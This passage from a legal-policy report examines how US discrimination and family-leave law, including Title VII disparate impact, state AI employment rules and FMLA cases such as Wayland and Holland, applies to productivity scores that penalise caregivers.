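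The harm to caregivers is hard to judge from the size of a gap in scores without knowing how employers act on those scores. Imagine two insurers where caregivers score 20 points below their colleagues. At one, managers cancel nine out of ten automatic warnings when they see that the person has just returned from leave. At the other, they cancel none. A study of scores would find no difference between the two insurers, although caregivers at the second receive ten times as many warnings. The evidence on fund managers suggests that a caregiver's career can also suffer lasting damage even if her score recovers completely.

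It is also unclear whether caregivers fare better or worse with scoring than without it. Managers without scores still decide who gets a bonus, and the experiments suggest that some of them would rate a mother lower without evidence. Researchers would need to compare similar workplaces with and without scoring, or follow one workplace before and after its employer introduced it. They would also need to count people who quit, because dismissal figures leave out a caregiver who resigns after two warnings.

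Employers hold most of the necessary records. Payroll systems contain dates of approved leave, monitoring software contains productivity scores, and personnel files contain decisions about workers. But few employers record who looks after an elderly relative, and many workers would be reluctant to tell them. Linking these records would show what happens to workers after formal leave, but it would miss caregivers who never take leave and work in short stretches between interruptions.

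## United States discrimination law and neutral productivity scores

A caregiver who loses a bonus because of her score cannot sue in federal court for discrimination against caregivers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other federal laws add age, disability and genetic information. None of these laws lists caring for a child or relative. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) acknowledged that caregivers are not a protected class, according to *EEOC Issues Guidance on Caregiving Responsibility Discrimination* (2007), a summary by the law firm Seyfarth.

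A caregiver therefore has to connect her low score to a trait that the law does protect. For most caregivers that trait is sex. Men can also bring sex discrimination claims, for example if a manager lowers targets for mothers but not for fathers.

Federal law also protects workers during pregnancy and after childbirth, but only for a short period. Title VII has treated discrimination over pregnancy and childbirth as sex discrimination since 1978. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act of 2022 also requires employers to make reasonable adjustments, which might include a temporarily lower target. The Act applies only to the worker's own condition, so it can help a woman recovering from a birth but not one whose one-year-old keeps her awake.

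The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from penalising a worker because of her known association with a disabled person. The claims handler could use it if her manager denied her a promotion because he assumed that a father with dementia would distract her. But her father's recovery from an operation may be too brief to count as a disability. The Act also gives her no right to a lower target, because the duty to accommodate covers only a worker's own disability. In *Larimer v. IBM* (2004), a federal appeals court accepted that a distracted worker could have a claim, but only if he could still do the job satisfactorily without an adjustment. A caregiver whose output actually fell might therefore lose.

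### Unequal treatment of mothers and fathers

The clearest sex discrimination claims involve disparate treatment. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused applications from women with preschool-age children but employed men with children of that age. Although women made up 75% to 80% of the people hired for the job, the Supreme Court still held that an employer could not have one hiring policy for mothers of small children and another for fathers. The Court left open whether the company might defend its policy by proving that family obligations affected women's work more than men's.

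A fixed formula usually applies in the same way to mothers and fathers, but managers who act on its scores can treat them differently, as they did in the experiment by Yavorsky and colleagues. If the insurer warned the claims handler at 80% but did not warn a father with the same score, the equal scores would help her case by making it harder for the insurer to argue that he was the better worker.

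The EEOC issued guidance on this kind of discrimination in 2007. Ogletree Deakins' *New EEOC Guidance Designed "To Assist" Employers* recounts one of its examples, in which an employer rejects Charmaine, a mother of two preschool-age children, for a training programme. Half of the people the employer chooses are women, but the only ones with preschool-age children are men, and Charmaine has a better record than several of them. The guidance treats this as sex discrimination. According to the same document, employers usually comply with Title VII when they treat parents of either sex the same as staff without children.

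In March 2022, the EEOC issued further guidance on caregiving during the pandemic. It explained that employers generally did not have to excuse poor performance caused by caregiving, but had to apply their standards consistently. An insurer that requires 160 tasks a month from every worker, regardless of leave taken, would have little reason for concern under either document.

It is unclear whether both documents still stand. Neither is among the ten items that the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins lists from the EEOC's 2026 regulatory agenda. But the agency's 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records was not on that list either, and the EEOC voted to rescind it in October (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Withdrawing the caregiver guidance would remove a useful explanation but would not change the law, because the 2007 document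 never had legal force and *Phillips* would still bind the courts.

### Naming the practice that lowers the score

A caregiver whose employer applies the same score to everyone needs the other theory, disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company required a high-school diploma or a passing test score for jobs in which neither was significantly related to performance. *Griggs* concerned race, but the Court applied the same approach to sex in 1977, as the National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) notes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

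The worker first identifies a particular employment practice. A monthly target that the insurer does not reduce for approved leave is specific, as is a leaderboard of raw totals or a rule that counts ten minutes without typing as idle. "The performance system" is probably too vague. If the insurer uses a trained model, she may not be able to say which part of it lowered her score. Title VII allows her to challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if she can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

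She must then show that this practice causes a disparity between women and men. Courts have not always accepted that strict absence rules do so. In 1991, a federal court in Illinois ruled against the company Warshawsky because its policy of dismissing first-year employees who needed long sick leave disproportionately affected pregnant women. But in *Stout v. Baxter Healthcare* (2002), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a probationary worker who exceeded a three-day limit on absence after a miscarriage. It reasoned that a ruling in the worker's favour would turn the ban on pregnancy discrimination into a guarantee of medical leave. An insurer could make a similar argument about a full-month target, although lowering the target would not require it to grant more leave than it had already approved.

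The insurer might also argue that the disparity comes from women doing more of the care at home and therefore taking more leave, not from its score. But the disparity in *Griggs* also began outside the company. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Duke Power had not created that difference, but its diploma requirement turned it into a difference in jobs.

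### How the four-fifths rule can miss mothers

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978, include a rule of thumb for deciding when a disparity is large enough to matter. The agencies compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group that receives a favourable outcome, such as a bonus or a passing score. If one group's rate is less than four fifths of the highest rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact.

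Suppose the insurer has 100 men and 100 women, and that 30 of the women are mothers of young children.

| Group | Workers | Pass | Selection rate | Ratio to men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Women without children | 70 | 42 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Mothers | 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.50 |
| All women | 100 | 51 | 51% | 0.85 |

The ratio for women is 0.85, above the 0.8 threshold, so the score appears acceptable even though mothers pass at half the men's rate. Including the 70 women without children in the average hides most of the effect. With these pass rates, the ratio would fall below 0.8 only if mothers made up more than 40% of the women.

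Passing the four-fifths rule does not give an employer a legal safe harbour. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and courts often rely on significance tests instead. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. With the same rates and roughly 250 of each, the gap would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a large employer could face a claim over a score that had passed its own four-fifths check.

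The more direct solution is to compare mothers with fathers. Courts have long accepted such "sex-plus" comparisons in disparate-treatment cases like *Phillips*, but have less experience with them in disparate-impact cases. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), a federal appeals court allowed women over 40 who had lost their jobs at a casino to bring a disparate-impact claim as a subgroup. Mothers could argue by analogy for a comparison with fathers, though courts in other circuits need not follow that decision.

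Fathers' results also determine whether there is a sex discrimination claim. Suppose 30 of the men are fathers and they pass at 30% too, while the other 70 men still pass at 60%. The overall rate for men is 51%, the same as for women, so the ratio is 1.00. The score harms 60 parents instead of 30, but none of them has a disparate-impact claim based on sex under Title VII. This could matter at a company like HCL, where the additional effect of children seems to have come mainly from fathers.

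### Job-relatedness and business necessity

If the worker proves a disparity, the statute requires the employer to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This is easier for a count of completed work than for the criteria that usually attract criticism. The National Women's Law Center mentions unnecessary degree requirements and credit checks, which reveal little about how well someone does a job. A count of closed claims, by contrast, measures work that a claims handler is employed to do. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer may even check a hiring test against outcomes such as production rate without first carrying out a full job analysis.

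The defence should depend on what the employer does with the score. The insurer could more easily justify using raw totals to plan staffing than to dismiss someone who completed 128 tasks in 128 available hours. An activity metric is even harder to defend because it can miss part of the job. UnitedHealth's software, for example, recorded social workers as idle while they talked to patients.

Employers have a stronger defence when the score determines pay. Title VII allows different pay under a system that measures earnings by the quantity or quality of production, as long as the employer does not intend to discriminate. In 2012, an appeals court held that Black brokers at Merrill Lynch could not use disparate impact to challenge retention bonuses based on the revenue they had produced. The same court had already allowed them to bring a class action over the firm's policies on forming teams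 and distributing accounts. By the same reasoning, the claims handler would have a weaker case against a bonus paid per task than against a rule that gave her the awkward files or a dismissal for a low score.

### A less discriminatory alternative

Even if the insurer proves business necessity, the worker can win by identifying a different practice that would meet the insurer's needs with less harm to women and that the insurer refuses to adopt. For an unadjusted target, the obvious alternative is output per available hour, which the insurer can calculate from leave dates it already holds.

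She would still have to show that the change reduces the disparity. Suppose six of the 21 mothers who failed did so only because of leave, and the new metric changes nobody else's result. Mothers' pass rate rises from 30% to 50%, the rate for all women from 51% to 57%, and the ratio of women's rate to men's from 0.85 to 0.95. The other 15 mothers still fail. If they worked more slowly because of interruptions, dividing by available hours does not help them, and an employer could fairly reply that any metric that helped them would ignore a real difference in output.

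The insurer may not add points to women's scores. Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by sex on tests used for hiring or promotion, and doing the same for other decisions could be disparate treatment. A formula that lowers the target of any worker who takes approved leave avoids this problem, because it applies equally to a man who takes time off to look after his mother.

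### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). In September, the EEOC told its staff to close charges that rested on disparate impact alone. A worker who complains to the agency about a neutral score can therefore no longer expect it to investigate and obtain the employer's data.

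The EEOC's National Enforcement Plan of 4 June 2026 made "repeated or overt discrimination" its first substantive priority, according to the legal blog Employment Law Worldview. Five days later, the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had requested. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. It proposed a much narrower version of the theory rather than rejecting it entirely.

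| What the parties must show | Established approach | Justice Department opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A specific practice causes a significant disparity | The practice itself, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices, causes the disparity |
| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Ordinary job requirements are presumptively job-related, and the practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful |
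| Alternative | Another practice would meet the employer's needs with less harm | The alternative must be equally effective, including on cost, and the employer wins if this is reasonably debatable |

Under the narrower version, the claims handler would probably lose. The insurer could blame the disparity on how families divide care, and a count of closed claims is a rational way to measure a claims handler's work. The insurer could also defeat the available-hours alternative by arguing that linking payroll records to the scoring software costs money.

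The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review, but the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. A separate proposal would end the guidelines' record-keeping requirements. Ogletree Deakins notes that the EEOC does not expect its rescission to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

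Rescission could leave some employers worse off, because they would still have to prove business necessity in a private lawsuit but would lose an officially approved way of doing so. Courts might continue to follow the guidelines' principles, since these draw on decades of research and case law. Ogletree Deakins, which represents employers, therefore advises its clients to keep their validation records. Some employers are already unsure whether to continue testing for bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

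In December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' figures on the race and sex of their workers, as Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. The agency had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The reports counted workers by job category and did not cover scores or caregiving, so they would not have revealed the problem in the insurance example. But they could show that fewer women were working in a type of job, which might have prompted someone to look at the scores.

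### The dispute over the Justice Department opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that the threat of lawsuits pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so a cautious employer may use racial quotas to keep its figures balanced. The office cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city said it feared a disparate-impact claim, but the Supreme Court held that discarding the results violated Title VII. The office also objects to the burden of proving that a test is valid. By its count, the Uniform Guidelines list 19 to 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the type of study.

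The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal by former officials, including Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, who both once chaired the EEOC. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that does not depend on motive. They also criticise the office for relying heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. In their view, disparate impact is one of the few legal protections against inadequately tested automated systems.

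In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) applies this argument to software that manages and judges workers' performance. She argues that any such tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. A volume score that isn't adjusted for leave does this only partly, because it also falls when a worker takes leave.

The critics have the stronger argument about what the statute means. In 1991, Congress overrode a Supreme Court decision that had required workers to disprove an employer's business justification, and required employers to prove one instead. A presumption that ordinary requirements are job-related is hard to reconcile with that change. The constitutional question is less settled. The majority in *Ricci* explained how the two parts of Title VII fit together, but expressly declined to decide whether its solution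 satisfied the Constitution. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*, which narrowed a similar provision of voting law, suggests that the Court might now be receptive to the office's argument. The former EEOC leaders reply that *Callais* concerned intentional, race-based redistricting and provides no basis for narrowing employment law.

The constitutional argument also fits caregivers' claims less well than many others, because it mostly concerns race, and courts examine distinctions by race more strictly than distinctions by sex. An insurer can fix an unadjusted target without a quota by lowering it for everyone who takes leave, regardless of sex. But the office argues that even a neutral change is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it cites a decision that extends the logic of *Ricci* to sex. An insurer would therefore be safer if it adopted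 available hours because the old score was inaccurate, and recorded that reason, than if it did so to raise the pass rate of women.

### What workers can still do in federal court

The opinion binds federal agencies in practice but not the courts. Neither an executive order nor the withdrawal of guidance can amend Title VII, and workers can still sue private employers for disparate impact. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 days of the decision, or 300 days where a state agency also handles such claims. When the EEOC closes the charge, it issues a notice that gives the worker 90 days to sue.

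Losing the EEOC's help is still a serious problem because a caregiver usually knows her own score but not her colleagues' scores, which she needs to show a disparity. Her lawyer can demand the records later in the lawsuit, but a judge may dismiss the case before then if she has too few facts to make her claim plausible. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to apply its stricter view of causation at that early stage.

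Few workers would risk a lawsuit over one lost bonus. A worker who wins a disparate-impact claim can recover lost pay and legal fees and obtain an order to change the practice, but can't recover the damages for emotional distress or the punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. Workers who sue as a group can share the cost, and a single formula applied across a company suits a class action better than hundreds of separate decisions by managers. However, many employment contracts require private arbitration and bar group claims.

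### Illinois

Some states give caregivers rights that federal law does not. Illinois is the most relevant because it protects workers with family responsibilities and regulates employers' use of AI. Since January 2025, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from discriminating against workers because they provide, or are perceived to provide, personal care to a family member. Personal care includes meeting a relative's basic medical, hygiene, nutritional or safety needs, and taking them to medical appointments. The claims handler could therefore bring a claim as a caregiver without proving that her employer would have treated a man better.

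A second amendment, which took effect in January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on the basis of any trait protected by the Act's employment provisions. It also requires them to tell workers when they use AI for certain decisions, including promotion, discipline, discharge and the terms of employment. Because family responsibilities are a protected trait, the two amendments together appear to cover AI that gives caregivers lower scores, even if no one intended it.

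This would change the result of the four-fifths example. An Illinois worker could compare the 30 mothers with the other 170 workers, assuming that none of those 170 has caring duties. The selection rates would be 30% and 60%, a ratio of 0.50 instead of 0.85. Low scores among fathers would strengthen this claim but weaken one under Title VII.

The Illinois law defines AI as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This covers a model trained on past reviews and a language model that drafts reviews. It probably does not cover a score such as claims closed divided by target, which only applies a rule that someone wrote down. An employer could therefore use a simple formula to impose the same penalty and avoid the AI provision, though the rest of the Act would still apply.

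The family-responsibilities amendment also states that employers do not have to modify reasonable workplace rules for caregivers, including rules on leave, scheduling, attendance and productivity, provided they apply those rules in accordance with the Act. An insurer would argue that a 160-task target is such a rule. The claims handler could reply that a rule with a discriminatory effect is not in accordance with the Act when the employer uses AI to apply it. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to settle the question. Workers have two years to file a complaint with the state's human rights department.

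### New Jersey, California and Colorado

In December 2025, while the federal government was moving away from disparate-impact liability, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover automated tools as well as human decisions. An employer must show that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest, which is much harder than showing that it is convenient or helpful. But New Jersey's employment law does not protect family responsibilities as such, so a caregiver still has to connect her score to sex, pregnancy or disability. A mother in the insurance example would have a state agency more willing to enforce the law, but she would not necessarily have a better comparison to support her claim.

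California has a similar gap. In 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made family caregiver status a protected trait. But since October 2025, state regulations have made clear that the ban on employment discrimination applies to automated-decision systems. California defines these systems more broadly than Illinois does, covering computational processes that make or assist an employment decision, so the definition could include a scoring formula that does not learn from data. Employers must keep the related records for four years, which would help a worker who discovers the problem late. An employer's bias testing, or lack of it, can also count as evidence for or against the employer.

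From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require large businesses to tell workers before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as promotion and dismissal. Businesses must also explain on request how the technology reached its result. An employer whose managers properly review each score would probably fall outside these rules.

Colorado's position is the least certain. In 2024, it passed a broad law that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk AI systems. The legislature postponed the start date to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers were still negotiating a replacement that year, so the duties in the original law may not apply. The original law protected traits such as sex and disability, but not caregiving.

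Several other places protect caregivers through laws that are not specific to AI. Delaware's employment law covers family responsibilities, and New York City's covers caregiver status. The city has a separate law on auditing automated hiring and promotion tools. A company that uses one scoring system nationwide may therefore face different claims from two employees in different places who have the same job, score and caregiving duties.

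The federal government is also challenging state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws that it considers unlawful, and criticised Colorado's law by name. The order cannot repeal a state law, and a successful lawsuit against an AI provision would not affect an ordinary ban on discrimination against caregivers. Illinois, for example, would still protect workers with family responsibilities if a court struck down its AI amendment.

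## United States leave law and unadjusted targets

The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) of 1993 gives some caregivers a simpler claim than discrimination law does. A worker who says her employer counted protected leave against her needs her own leave dates, her target and evidence of what the employer did with the result. She does not have to show how women or parents scored as a group, which a disparate-impact case would require, and she can sue without first going to the EEOC.

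### Who can take leave, and for what

The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year. They can use it to care for a child, spouse or parent with a serious health condition, to look after a newborn or a newly adopted or fostered child, or to deal with their own serious health condition. When there is a medical need, they can take it a day or a few hours at a time. The Act does not normally cover care for siblings, grandparents or parents-in-law.

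Courts disagree about what counts as care under the Family and Medical Leave Act. Baker Donelson's *Vegas and the FMLA* (2014) describes a woman who looked after her ill mother on a trip to Las Vegas unrelated to medical treatment. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that this was care, in conflict with other courts.

A worker is eligible for FMLA leave after 12 months with an employer if she has worked at least 1,250 hours in the past year. Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Reinforces Importance of Careful Communications Regarding FMLA Coverage* (2008) explains the "50/75" rule, under which the employer must also have at least 50 employees within 75 miles of her worksite. A 2018 Labor Department survey found that only 56% of American employees were eligible.

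Courts apply the 1,250-hour threshold strictly. Ogletree Deakins describes a postal worker who lost her case because she had worked 1,248.8 hours. Working three eight-hour days a week for 52 weeks adds up to 1,248 hours, so a caregiver who cuts her week to three days can lose the right to protected leave.

The Act supports two kinds of claim. In an interference claim, the worker argues that her employer denied her something the Act entitles her to, without having to prove a bad motive. In a retaliation claim, she argues that her employer punished her for taking leave, and she must prove that the leave was a reason for the punishment. Manning (2006), in *The Interference and Discrimination Provisions of the FMLA*, discusses how inconsistently courts distinguish the two. The Ninth Circuit, for example, treats punishment for taking leave as interference, which makes such cases easier for workers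 there.

### Full-time duties during part-time work

The Seventh Circuit has ruled on unadjusted targets in three main cases. Each time, it reversed a lower court that had decided for the employer without a trial, because a jury could have sided with the worker. None of the decisions found that the employer had broken the law.

*Lewis v. School District #70* (Seventh Circuit, 2008) concerned Debra Lewis, the bookkeeper of an Illinois school district. Both of her parents became terminally ill in 2004, and she cared for them at home. She missed 72.5 of 242 working days that fiscal year, or 30%. She did much of the bookkeeping in the evenings and at weekends, but the district still expected her to do the whole job and hired no part-time help. In her performance review, the superintendent wrote that most of her weaker ratings were "a direct result of your reduced hour schedule". The district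 then told her she missed too much work and gave her a choice between resigning and moving permanently to a lower-paid job.

The Seventh Circuit reasoned that leave is "illusory" if the employer still demands full-time results. The district could have given some of Lewis's duties to colleagues, hired part-time help or transferred her temporarily. Lewis claimed only retaliation, so the district's motive mattered, and board members had called the Act "ludicrous" while discussing her. But the district also had evidence of errors, including a tax penalty of about $163,000 over forms for 2001, long before her parents fell ill. The court left a jury to decide whether she lost her job because of such errors or because of her absences.

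The Seventh Circuit's *Pagel v. TIN Inc* (2012) concerned a packaging salesman with a heart condition. His manager dismissed him partly for missing sales expectations, and had also criticised how few sales calls he made per day. According to the salesman, the manager's daily averages included days he had spent in treatment. Including such days understates how many calls a person makes per day worked. Someone who makes 48 calls in 16 working days averages three a day, but only 2.4 if the manager also counts four days in hospital.

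Later courts have followed the Seventh Circuit's rule that an employer does not have to lower its standards "for the time an employee is actually on the job", but may have to adjust them to avoid penalising her for protected absence. In the simplest case the adjustment is proportional. The Employer Handbook's *Employers must adjust employee performance standards to avoid penalizing employees* gives the example of a widget maker with a monthly quota of 100, which should fall to 50 if she is on leave for half the month.

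This comes close to requiring employers to measure output per available hour. If the claims handler's 32 hours with her father were FMLA leave, the insurer could not safely discipline her for completing 128 tasks instead of 160. If she completed only 112 tasks in her 128 available hours, the insurer could count the other 16 missing tasks against her, even if her father's interruptions caused the shortfall.

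### Wayland's 80% schedule

The Seventh Circuit's *Wayland v. OSF Healthcare System* (2024) provides the clearest numbers. Marianne Wayland managed a department of about 30 people that trained staff when OSF took over hospitals. She took medical leave rather than caregiving leave, but the same ban on interference applies to both.

By her account, she missed about a day a week over the 30 weeks from October 2018 to April 2019. That is about 30 of 150 working days, so she was available for 80% of a full-time schedule, the same share as the claims handler. OSF told her that she had "no choice" but to meet all its goals. The Seventh Circuit held that a jury that believed her could find that OSF had demanded 100% of the work in 80% of the time and so deprived her of the benefit of her leave.

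OSF had also made the goals harder. Her team used to have six to twelve months to integrate one hospital and now had four months to integrate two, at least three times the pace. The FMLA would not have stopped OSF from setting this pace for a full-time manager, but it could require OSF to allow for the days she was away.

The parties disagreed on how many days those were. A human resources employee put the number at about ten, or less than 7% of the period, which would justify a target of 93% instead of 80%.

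OSF put Wayland on an improvement plan in May 2019, after her leave had ended, and dismissed her in July. It cited her results under the plan, staff complaints and a poor survey score. The majority thought a jury could disbelieve this explanation, partly because OSF had told her that the plan did not reflect any deficiency in her performance.

Judge Kirsch dissented, although he agreed that dismissing someone for missing unadjusted standards can be unlawful. His objection was that the majority had spread her leave evenly over seven months. On his reading, she took nearly five weeks in one block in November and December and only about nine days after that. In round numbers, his version looks like this:

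| Period | Working days | Days of leave | Share of full-time hours available |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to 10 December 2018 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 11 December 2018 to April 2019 | 100 | 9 | 91% |
| Whole period | 150 | 34 | 77% |

Most of the complaints and new deadlines that led to the plan came in 2019, when she was working close to full time, and she took no leave during the plan. He concluded that something other than leave had caused the shortfall.

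The disagreement matters when choosing a scoring period. A flat 80% target for all seven months would have been too high for Wayland in the autumn and too low in the spring, so an employer that scores people monthly should adjust each month's target for the leave taken in it. This works well for claims opened and closed in a day, but less well for long projects, because one that stalls in November can still be late in February, when the records show hardly any leave. The dissent would count that delay against her. It would be fairer to check whether the project was already behind when she came back.

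### Holland's daily quota

*Holland v. The Methodist Hospitals*, decided in the Northern District of Indiana in 2016, is the closest of these cases to automated scoring. Sandra Holland worked on patients' unpaid bills and had a quota of 65 accounts a day, but her 2012 review recorded an average of 62. She took intermittent leave for her own health and testified that the hospital had not always subtracted it when calculating her average. Her manager testified that the calculation excluded time away from work, but that too much time off could still affect the figures on the spreadsheet.

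Neither side gave the court the spreadsheets, but a rough calculation suggests why they mattered. The hospital's leave administrator recorded 82.5 hours of FMLA leave for her that year. In a working year of 2,000 hours, counting those hours as time worked would lower an average of 65 accounts to 62.3, a drop that would account for nearly all of her shortfall. Her manager's list showed 168 hours of absence, so the actual effect depends on which hours the hospital counted as time worked.

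The Northern District of Indiana sent this claim to trial. The hospital had dismissed Holland for rudeness, not for missing her quota, but the court held that an interference claim does not require a dismissal or other punishment. An employer can therefore violate the Act through the target alone. A worker still gets no remedy unless the violation harmed her, so she may recover little for a low score that nobody acts on.

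Holland also lost on her request to start and finish work earlier on some days so that she could attend physical therapy. The court held that this was not a request for leave, because her total hours would have stayed the same. The FMLA likewise gives a father no right to stop work at three and finish after his children's bedtime.

### Rulings elsewhere

Courts outside the Seventh Circuit have reached similar results. In *Wojan v. Alcon Laboratories, Incorporated* (2008), a case in the Eastern District of Michigan, the drug company Alcon measured its sales representatives mainly against annual quotas and ranked them nationally. Rebecca Wojan ranked 23rd before she took three months of maternity leave and 89th afterwards. Alcon did not adjust her quota, and its financial year began on 1 December, so two months of her leave counted towards her 2005 score. Alcon put her on an improvement plan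 because of that score and dismissed her in March 2006, more than a year after she had returned.

Alcon argued that it never adjusted quotas for anyone. Such consistency often protects an employer from a claim of disparate treatment, but the Eastern District of Michigan rejected the argument because the FMLA gives each worker a right that does not depend on how the employer treats other people. The case also shows a weakness in proportional targets. Wojan's supervisor wrote in March 2005 that her activity had returned to its old level but that her sales had slipped while she was gone. The rule in *Pagel* does little to settle who should bear such a delayed loss.

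In *Gostola v. Charter Communications, LLC*, a worker who had looked after an ill parent won her case in the Eastern District of Michigan. According to The Employer Handbook's *If you have salespeople who take FMLA leave, drop everything*, Charter required Dixie Gostola to bring in 60% of her projected revenue over three months, including the month of her leave. If the projections were the same for each month and she sold nothing during the leave month, she would have needed to reach 90% in each of the other two. She missed the goal, was moved to a stricter plan and lost her job a month later. Charter did not dispute that it had counted the leave month, so the judge ruled for her without a trial.

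The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, asks whether leave was a "negative factor" in the employer's decision. In *Xin Liu v. Amway Corporation* (2003), a scientist's evaluation score fell by 19% while she was on maternity leave, and Amway used the score to select her for layoff. Her supervisor had set the score himself, partly on qualities such as "being upbeat", so there was no target to adjust, but the Ninth Circuit still sent the case to trial.

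Employers win when they can show that an employee's poor performance had nothing to do with leave. In *Anderson v. Nations Lending*, the law firm Manatt reports, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a woman whose employer discovered numerous deficiencies in her work while she was away. The employer in *Burciaga v. Ravago* won in the Eighth Circuit even though it had dismissed a customer service representative at about the time she asked for leave to care for her son. Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, uses that decision to advise employers to rely on measurable data.

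### Attendance points and bonuses

Many employers give workers a point for each absence, whatever the reason, and dismiss anyone who collects too many. Labor Department regulations prohibit employers from counting FMLA leave toward these points. Since 2023, New York has barred points for any legally protected absence.

A points system can also penalise leave indirectly. In the Sixth Circuit's *Dyer v. Ventra Sandusky, LLC* (2019), the employer removed a point after every 30 days of perfect attendance. It gave Jerremy Dyer no points for his FMLA leave, but restarted the 30-day count each time he took some, so his old points stayed on his record and he eventually reached the limit. The court reversed a judgment for the employer. Someone 20 days into the count when leave begins should be able to resume at 20. Employers also make simpler mistakes, as in the Eighth Circuit's *Lovland v. Employers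 Mutual Casualty Co* (2012), where a warning about absences included 18 hours of protected leave.

The same regulations are less generous about bonuses. An employer may deny a bonus for reaching a goal, such as a number of products sold, to someone who missed the goal because of FMLA leave, as long as it treats people on comparable leave for other reasons the same way. The insurer could therefore deny the claims handler a bonus for completing 160 tasks, even though it could not safely discipline her for completing only 128. Since many employers use scores mainly to reward people, this exception may leave much of the penalty in place.

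### Caregivers who take no leave

The FMLA protects absence for care, so it does little for a caregiver who is never formally absent. The Seventh Circuit decided *Nicholson v. Pulte Homes Corporation* (2012) on the same day as *Pagel*. Donna Nicholson sold houses while helping her father, who had leukaemia, and her mother, who had kidney disease. She made no sales in April, May or June 2009, and her employer dismissed her. The court accepted that she could have qualified for leave. But before the company decided to dismiss her, she had asked for only one day off, and she had told her supervisor that she drove her mother to appointments on her days off to avoid disrupting her work. The company won because she had not given adequate notice that she needed leave. Because she kept the care out of working hours, there was also no absence for which a court could adjust her target.

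Interruptions at home cause the same difficulty. A parent who works with a healthy toddler in the room counts as working under the FMLA, however often the child interrupts. The claims handler has more options because her father is ill. Employers must let workers take medically necessary leave in blocks of an hour or less, so she could record some of the time she spends helping him as leave, which would reduce her available hours. But she might lose pay for that time, and few people would report every ten-minute interruption.

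For part of 2020, Congress covered ordinary childcare as well. The Families First Coronavirus Response Act gave parents up to 12 weeks of leave, most of it at two-thirds pay up to a cap, if they could not work or telework because a school or nursery had closed. Parents qualified after only 30 days in the job. This was a form of FMLA leave, so the ban on interference applied, and a parent could have used the reasoning in *Pagel* to argue for a lower target. But the law did not cover private companies with 500 or more employees, such as Microsoft, and a parent who kept working slowly at home was not on leave. The right expired on 31 December 2020, and the FMLA now provides no leave to parents of a healthy child when a school closes.

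### Pregnancy and nursing breaks

The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act covers employers with at least 15 workers and has no minimum period of service, so it protects many people who are not eligible for FMLA leave. The EEOC's 2024 guidance on the Act addresses quotas. In one example, a call-centre worker takes two hours of unpaid rest each afternoon, and her employer may have to proportionately reduce the number of calls it requires. If she makes up the time later in the day, her target and her pay can stay the same.

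That guidance may change. In 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the EEOC's rule that concern abortion, and Lucas, the agency's chair, has said she wants to reconsider other parts. The duty to accommodate would remain, because it is in the statute.

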